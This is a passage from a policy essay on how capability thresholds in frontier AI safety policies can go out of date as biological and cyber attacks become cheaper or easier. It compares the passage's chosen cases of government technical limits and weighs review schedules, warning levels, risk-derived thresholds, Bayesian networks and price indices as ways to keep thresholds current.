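In the February report, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons as low but with substantial uncertainty. It rated novel weapons as the higher risk even though its best model hadn't reached the threshold for them, so a crossed threshold doesn't necessarily mean a higher remaining risk. One reason for the higher rating may be that the company had strong safeguards against known weapons, but its only listed mitigation for novel ones was to keep monitoring its models'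 abilities.

It is also hard for outsiders to tell how close models are to a threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which experts used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research tasks for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. Their equivalent estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made frequent errors of judgement. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model was below the threshold but wanted to know what result would have put it above. Without an answer, nobody outside the company can say how long the threshold will last.

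### Limits set by governments

Governments were setting technical limits long before AI companies were, and three cases resemble capability thresholds fairly closely. In each, officials picked a number as a stand-in for danger, and the technology then changed.

| Limit | What it measures | Who can change it | How long a figure lasted | Effect of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US computer exports, 1995–2006 | Theoretical operations per second | The president, after reporting to Congress | 5 months to about 4 years | Looser every time |
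| US reporting rule for AI training, 2023 | Total operations used in training | The commerce secretary | Under 15 months | Repealed before any revision |
| EU rule for general-purpose AI, 2024 | Total operations used in training | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Same figure when duties began in August 2025 | – |
| US guidance on DNA orders, 2010 | Shortest sequence that sellers should screen | The US health department | 13 years | Tighter |

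### Computer exports

During the 1990s the United States required a licence to export powerful computers to countries such as China, India and Russia, because such machines could help design nuclear weapons and break codes. It measured them by composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For civilian buyers in these countries, the White House announced the following limits, above which an exporter needed a licence:

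| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months on average. Congress had tried to slow the increases. The defence authorisation act for 1998 required the president to report to Congress before raising the level at which exporters had to notify the government, and then to wait 180 days. Ordinary business computers were improving so quickly that Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

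The White House argued that it made little sense to restrict machines that buyers could soon get almost anywhere. This is essentially an argument about marginal risk with a moving baseline. A computer that could run weapons simulations in 1995 was no less dangerous in 2002, but an American refusal to sell it would make less difference.

Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, thought the government had justified these changes poorly. Their August 2002 report on the increase to 190,000 MTOPS was titled *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls*. By law, the president had to consider both the military uses of the newly decontrolled computers and whether foreign buyers could get them elsewhere. When a limit rises along with the market, it can easily end up just following what is sold, without anyone assessing how much risk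 the increases have added.

The measure itself was also failing. In another report, from December 2000, the auditors called the system ineffective, partly because users could link ordinary computers to match the performance of a restricted machine. Raising or lowering the limit could not solve this, because the limit applied to single computers.

In April 2006 the Commerce Department adopted a different measure, adjusted peak performance. It counts only high-precision arithmetic and gives more weight to vector processors, which carry out the same operation on many numbers at once and are particularly useful for scientific simulation. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. Although this measure described the machines of concern more accurately, regulators still had to raise the limit repeatedly, and by the early 2020s it had reached 70.

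For biological thresholds, the 2006 change is probably more instructive than the increases before it. A developer that indexed its threshold to the price of DNA per base could update the index every year and still miss a new method that made that price unimportant.

### Training compute

The US and EU rules for AI rely on a similar kind of number, the total operations a developer uses to train a model. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the figure was $10^{23}$. The commerce secretary was supposed to replace these interim figures with better technical criteria and update those criteria regularly.

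President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but hadn't finished them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. The change of government ended the threshold before technical progress had much chance to make it obsolete. California later used the same threshold in its frontier AI law, SB-53. The law requires the state's technology department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update its definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

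Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The threshold dates from the Act's adoption in 2024 and hadn't changed by August 2025, when the duties attached to it began to apply.

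EU lawmakers expected the figure to go out of date. The same article lets the Commission amend it through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law, and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects.

The Commission could have good reason to lower the figure as algorithms improve, or to raise it as cheaper computing lets many more companies exceed it, including some with fairly ordinary models. The power to amend the figure solves the procedural problem, but the Commission still has to judge which effect matters more.

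### The screening length for DNA orders

DNA screening is the closest of the three cases to biological thresholds, because DNA synthesis is one of the technologies whose prices have fallen. In October 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance for companies that sell synthetic double-stranded DNA. It recommended that they check customers and compare orders of at least 200 base pairs with the sequences of regulated pathogens and toxins.

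In 2020 the department asked for comments on revising the guidance, and in October 2023 it published a new version that covers more kinds of genetic material and more of the companies and people who handle it. The new version also lowers the recommended minimum to 50 nucleotides, but only from October 2026, to give sellers time to prepare. The original figure therefore stood for 13 years before the department revised it, and the new one was due to apply about six years after the request for comments.

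For comparison, the price of assembled genes fell 25-fold between 2007 and 2017, by Carlson's figures. The department wanted to keep up with changes in synthesis technology, so this is the one case in which a government tightened a limit partly because the biological tools themselves had advanced. But the limit was a length, and no formula linked it to prices.

The guidance is only a recommendation. In 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a framework that would have made screening a condition of federal research funding, with the same planned move to 50 nucleotides in October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed without a replacement, leaving it uncertain when or whether the shorter length would become a funding condition.

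### What so few cases can show

These cases are too few and too varied to give an average lifespan for a threshold. The thresholds measure different things, and some ended because a technology improved, others because officials or executives changed their minds. The cases are also unrepresentative, because a limit that nobody needed to revise would attract little attention and would be unlikely to appear here.

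These cases are better evidence about which way revisions go. Computers and synthetic DNA both became much cheaper, yet the US government loosened its export limits on computers and tightened its screening guidance on DNA, probably because the two rules affected ordinary customers differently. A fixed export limit would have blocked sales of more and more standard business computers, which gave manufacturers a strong reason to complain. Screening shorter DNA sequences means more checks, but most customers can still buy what they want. A developer that strengthens its safeguards is somewhere between these two cases, because filters on biological questions hinder legitimate researchers as well as attackers.

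That pressure matters for any threshold a company can revise by itself. When laboratory costs fall, a developer that tightens its threshold takes on an expense its competitors may avoid, while one that loosens it saves money. The computer export limits rose every time the government reviewed them under commercial pressure, so regular reviews may not keep risk constant.

The cases are weaker evidence about how falling prices affect thresholds. Anthropic hasn't cited laboratory costs in any revision of its policy, but the policy is only three years old, and AI improved so quickly in that time that slower changes had little chance to matter. The DNA guidance lasted long enough for prices to change a lot, and officials eventually revised it. A threshold that models take ten years to reach would also be exposed to large price changes, whereas one they reach in twenty months is more likely to need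 clearer wording and better tests.

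## Ways of tying a threshold to attack difficulty

Developers and researchers have published several ways of keeping a threshold up to date, which differ mostly in how much they leave to the developer. No policy yet appears to use an indexed threshold in biology, meaning one that moves by a stated rule when there is a change in a measured quantity, such as a series of prices. Anthropic and Google rely mainly on judgement, though a less prominent policy could contain such a rule.

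| Method | What people look at | Who decides | What changes | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Whatever the reviewers choose | The developer | Possibly the threshold | Nobody has to consider attack difficulty |
| Review after an event | Signs of a sudden change, usually in the model | The developer | The assessment, and possibly the threshold | A slow change may never trigger it |
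| Intermediate warning level | Test results and expert assessments | The developer, sometimes with outside experts | Safeguards or closer tests start earlier | The developer can move the level |
| Capability limit derived from a risk threshold | Estimated probability and severity of harm | Ideally a regulator limits the harm and the developer works out the capability | The permitted capability | The estimates are unreliable |

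### Reviews and what triggers them

All twelve policies that METR catalogued describe how the developer will update them, and nine cover how often it will test its models. Frequent tests don't keep a threshold current, though, because a developer that tested every month against a threshold from 2023 would still be relying on its 2023 judgement about how much help is too much.

Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, seven to nine months apart. That is probably often enough to keep up with prices. The price of assembled genes would fall by a little under a quarter between versions at 33% a year, the average rate Carlson recorded. But a scheduled review may not cover prices, because reviewers can spend all of it on wording and new AI abilities, as Anthropic's changelog suggests its own reviewers mostly did.

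A review triggered by an event can come sooner, but the events in current policies mostly concern the model. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Suppose Google released a model just below a threshold and laboratory automation then became much cheaper. The model could now contribute more to an attack, but this wouldn't trigger a new full assessment because the model hadn't changed. Google could still notice the increased risk, because it monitors its models after release and considers information from sources other than the models.

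Anthropic refined its rules for updates between regular reports in May 2026, but the rules also concern the risks of individual models. OpenAI's practice of recording the conditions under which it would no longer accept a risk suits changes in the outside world better, provided that someone checks the conditions. Even then, a price that falls by 10% every year may never produce an event that anyone would notice.

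### Warning levels below the main threshold

Google already had one kind of warning level, the alert thresholds just below its critical levels. It added a second kind, Tracked Capability Levels, in an April 2026 update to an existing announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). These cover significant risks from models less capable than the critical levels describe, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and risks from automated AI research and misaligned models. Google applies its safeguards in proportion to the risk. A model that reaches a critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that releasing it is safe enough.

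According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warning alerts of this kind.

Lower warning levels are easier to test. Developers can't run a whole biological attack as a test, so they can nearly always point to some step that nobody has shown the model can help with. If the threshold describes the complete attack, they can cite that step as a reason to say the model hasn't reached the threshold. A warning level can instead depend on results developers can collect, such as how long participants take to complete a harmless task or how often an expert has to correct the model. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards, although it was discussing automated AI research.

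A lower warning level also helps if attacks get easier and the main threshold ought to be stricter, because a model between the two levels already has some safeguards. But the warning level is set at a fixed level of ability too, so it goes out of date for the same reasons as the main threshold.

The developer can also move the alert threshold. When a model reaches one of Google's alert thresholds, the company may update the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the alert was too sensitive, but it would also let a company raise the threshold after each awkward warning, and outsiders would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

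### Thresholds stated as a cost or a time

A few developers have tied a threshold directly to the difficulty of an attack, but only for cyberattacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper by Krystal Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, collects the examples. Magic, an AI start-up, based a threshold partly on a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain serious attacks for a malicious expert. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped this measure, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why.

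A ratio like Magic's doesn't keep risk constant when costs fall for reasons other than AI. In an invented example, a project costs $10 million without AI, and a model reaches the threshold if it cuts that cost to $1 million. If cheaper tools then bring the cost without AI down to $2 million, a model has to cut it to $200,000 to reach the threshold. A model that cut it to $300,000 would not reach the threshold, even though $300,000 is far less than the original $1 million.

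Magic's threshold also has a clause with a fixed budget. A model meets it if, with the model's help, a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure after three months and $1 million of computing. As computing gets cheaper, $1 million buys more of it, so weaker models could meet this clause. Falling costs can therefore make one part of a threshold looser and another part stricter.

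### Deriving a capability limit from a fixed limit on harm

The most direct way to allow for changes in attack difficulty is to fix the amount of harm that society will tolerate and work out from it how capable a model may be. Koessler and colleagues, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe how to do this:

1. Someone sets a risk threshold, for example a maximum increase in the yearly probability of an attack that kills a given number of people.
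2. Analysts build a risk model, which maps the routes from a model's abilities and other factors to the harm. They may have to start with a few important scenarios.
3. They use the risk model to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold.

If attacks later become easier, analysts can repeat the third step with new information and leave the first step unchanged. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as future-proof partly because such thresholds don't name specific safety measures, which could soon be out of date.

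The earlier radio repair example, in which the score is the percentage chance of getting each of ten steps right, illustrates the recalculation. Suppose society will tolerate an average of one complete repair a year. If ten amateurs try each year, each can have at most a 10% chance of success. The highest permitted score is then about 79 points, because the tenth root of 0.10 is about 0.79.

| Situation | Amateurs who try each year | Score without the model | Highest permitted score | Most the model may add |
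|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 60 | 79 | 19 |
| Other tools improve | 10 | 70 | 79 | 9 |
| Tools improve and more people try | 20 | 70 | 74 | 4 |

The tolerated harm is the same in every row. The permitted help shrinks first because the other tools are better, and then because more people are attempting attacks. A price series might not show the second change.

The table also shows that the result depends heavily on the estimated number of attempts. If that estimate ranged from three to thirty amateurs a year, the highest permitted score could be anywhere from 71 to 90. Other tools already score 70, so the model could be allowed to add anywhere from 1 to 20 points. Real attacks are much harder to estimate, partly because companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence about possible attackers.

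For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. A company might find that a capability threshold allows too much risk but keep it because the capability is very beneficial or there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. This flexibility is sensible while estimates are poor, but it leaves the company free to ignore an inconvenient result. They also point out that companies have mostly set capability thresholds by considering whether harm is possible, not how likely it is. This can make a threshold too strict, so recalculating it wouldn't always tighten it.

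Choosing the limit on harm is also difficult. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion. The period the limit covers also matters, since a 12-month limit would suit a company's yearly planning but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

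They argue that regulators should ideally set the limit, because the public bears the harm. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) suggest that regulators require developers to model the risks and independent experts audit the models. Regulators would then compare the results with a limit they had set beforehand. Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as one input to a risk model, because it doesn't measure harm or likelihood. On that view, the price of laboratory work would be another input.

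### The Bayesian-network proposal

Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to model risk for cyber thresholds and to keep the model up to date. A Bayesian network is a diagram of factors joined by arrows. Each factor has a few possible states, such as low, medium and high, with a probability for each. An arrow from one factor to another means that the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second. The last factor could be the risk level, with states from low to intolerable.

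The factors would include what the AI model can do, how easily people can get it, how attackers behave, how well defences work and how quickly victims recover. The evidence would come from model tests, incident records, academic studies and expert opinion. Jackson and colleagues include the availability and cost of malicious AI services among the things to measure, so the network could take a price as a direct input.

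Updating follows Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts first put a 30% chance on a model giving novices substantial help with some harmless laboratory project. A trial then finds a clear benefit. Such a result would turn up 80% of the time if the model really did help and 20% of the time if it didn't. The new probability is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63.$$

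This change then affects the probabilities further along the network. If novices complete the project 10% of the time with substantial help and 2% of the time without it, their overall chance of completing it rises from 4.4% to 7.1%.

Data are often scarce, so Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as a set of observations, with a larger set for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert puts a success rate at 20%, and analysts count this as 10 observations. If 30 real attempts then produce 15 successes, the combined estimate is 17 out of 40, or about 43%. If they had counted the opinion as 100 observations, the estimate would be 35 out of 130, or about 27%, so a confident expert's opinion can keep the estimate near 20% even when half of the real attempts succeed.

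Their worked example is phishing. In one study they cite, 54% of recipients clicked on links in AI-written messages, about the same as for messages by human experts and far above the 12% for traditional ones. The same study found that an AI model could detect about 97% of such messages without false alarms. The network can include this evidence about defence as well as attack, while a capability threshold would reflect only the click rates.

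The example is far from a usable threshold. Its diagram shows how factors such as the quality of AI writing and the strength of email filters could affect whether an employee opens a malicious message, but it gives no probability that the threshold has been crossed. Jackson and colleagues call their small networks "toy" models and acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning test results into probabilities. They also warn that someone has to review a network's structure regularly, as well as its numbers. If a new technology let attackers skip a step, a network built around that step would give wrong results even if analysts kept its numbers up to date.

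Jackson and colleagues chose cybersecurity partly because it has better data than other areas of AI risk. Biology has far fewer incidents to learn from, so a biological network would depend more on expert opinion. Analysts have used such networks where data are scarce, such as for ship collisions and chemical accidents, but those uses don't show how accurate a network would be for deliberate attacks.

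### What could drive an index

A formula that ties a threshold to attack difficulty needs a quantity to track. Prices are one option, and researchers have published at least three others that partly indicate how hard an attack is.

| Quantity | How directly it reflects attack difficulty | Delay | Cost | How easily someone could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input prices | Poorly, because it leaves out skill and defences | Short, if anyone still collects the prices | Low | Moderately, by choosing a convenient series |
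| Repeated novice trials | Well for hands-on skill, but not for the rest of an attack | A year or more | High, about $1.9 million for the largest | Moderately, through the choice of tasks and participants |
| Expert probability estimates | Well in principle, though they record beliefs | Weeks or months | Fairly low | Easily, through the choice of experts and questions |
| Task length | Well for some computer work, poorly for laboratory work | Short | Moderate, because skilled people have to time the tasks | Moderately, because results depend on the testers' effort |

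An AI company can't do much to change the price of DNA, which is an advantage of tying a threshold to prices rather than to the other quantities. But someone would have to start collecting the prices again before a threshold could use them.

A series of novice trials would measure skill much better. The group without AI is more useful for tracking attack difficulty, since any change in its success rate would come from better equipment, kits and instructions. But few novices succeed, so the trials would have to be large. By the usual sample-size formula, each trial would need about 320 people in its group without AI to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate from one trial to the next, starting from the 6.6% in Hong and colleagues' trial. That is more than four times as many people as Hong and colleagues had in that group. With smaller trials, the index would move mostly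 by chance.

Of the four methods, only expert estimates can address the probability of harm directly, but they vary enormously, as the forecasts of future epidemics showed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that experts disagreed more about more capable models. When estimating how many attacks each group would attempt in a year, they moderately agreed that weaker models would bring real but limited gains in efficiency. For the most capable models, they disagreed about whether faster technical work or practical constraints, such as the risk of detection, would matter more. An index based on their estimates would therefore be least reliable for the most dangerous models.

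Task-length measures rate a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need to do the same work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions one such measure, the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts. Cyber tests now include tasks of known length. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes a British and American government assessment from July 2026 that used a simulated company network, which a human expert would need about twenty hours to get through. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten, and Kimi K3, which anyone can download, succeeded once in ten.

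These results come quickly and are easy to understand, but they depend on more than the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points to an experiment in which the software around an open-weight model contributed greatly to its cyber results. A developer that wanted a low score could test with worse software. Because task length measures what models can do, it also wouldn't reflect changes in defences or equipment prices. It would be a poor fit for laboratory work, where many of the hours are spent waiting and a person still has to do much of the rest by hand.

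Another possible measure is how long attackers spend on a project. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses it to sort attackers into tiers, because patient attackers can learn from failures and wait for better conditions. If AI or cheaper equipment shortened the work, less patient attackers could succeed. But the data behind the tiers are only proxies. For cyberattacks, one proxy is the number of days intruders stay in a network before anyone detects them, which depends on the defenders as much as on the attackers' plans.

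None of the four measures would be a safe basis for a formula that automatically sets thresholds in biology. Price data is the cheapest to collect and the hardest for a developer to influence, but it is also the least direct measure of attack difficulty.

### Objections to indexing

One objection is that an index would make a rough guess look precise. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and mislead people who use them to compare different dangers. A threshold that moved by 7% because an index had moved by 7% would look more scientific than it was. The usual reply is to give a range and leave a safety margin. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires such a margin to allow for changes in the sources of risk, mistakes in the assessment and safeguards that don't work as well as expected. According to *Open Problems*,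 companies often leave it out. A fixed threshold is no more certain, because it also depends on a guess about how hard an attack is. The objection is therefore mainly an argument against automatic adjustment.

Companies could also choose a convenient index. At Carlson's average rates, the price of short DNA strands would fall by 47% in five years and the price of assembled genes by 86%. A developer that wanted to avoid tightening its threshold could choose the short strands and plausibly defend the choice. Setting the rule in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that some level of risk is acceptable. But as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge, it also increases the incentive to produce a low risk estimate. They suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors and give each assessor only part of the problem. An assessor who estimates one step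 can't easily skew the total estimate. These remedies need a regulator with enough expertise, which a voluntary policy lacks.

A third worry is that a moving threshold is no longer a firm promise. A developer that can say the index changed is harder to accuse of breaking its word. Defenders of risk thresholds can answer that the developer is still making a promise, about the harm it will tolerate and the method of calculation. This is a fair answer if the developer publishes both and can't revise them alone.

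Developers can also promise minimum safeguards that don't depend on the calculation, as Anthropic does for chemical and biological weapons. However, Anthropic says the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public plan for improving safety, are not hard commitments. An index attached to goals like these would do little to bind a developer.

Finally, a detailed measure of attack difficulty could help attackers decide where to spend their effort, by showing which steps are hardest and which are getting easier. Jackson and colleagues value the Bayesian network partly because people can trace a risk estimate back to its causes and find the factors that affect it most. An attacker would want the same information from a network that models biological attacks.

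One option is to publish the overall result and give the details only to auditors and regulators. Anthropic already does something similar with its Risk Reports, which it publishes with some redactions and aims to have outside experts review. But secrecy makes the problem of convenient choices worse, because the public can't check the calculation. An index built from price series would reveal little, since sellers already publish their prices, but the measures that reflect attack difficulty most directly are generally the most dangerous to publish in full.
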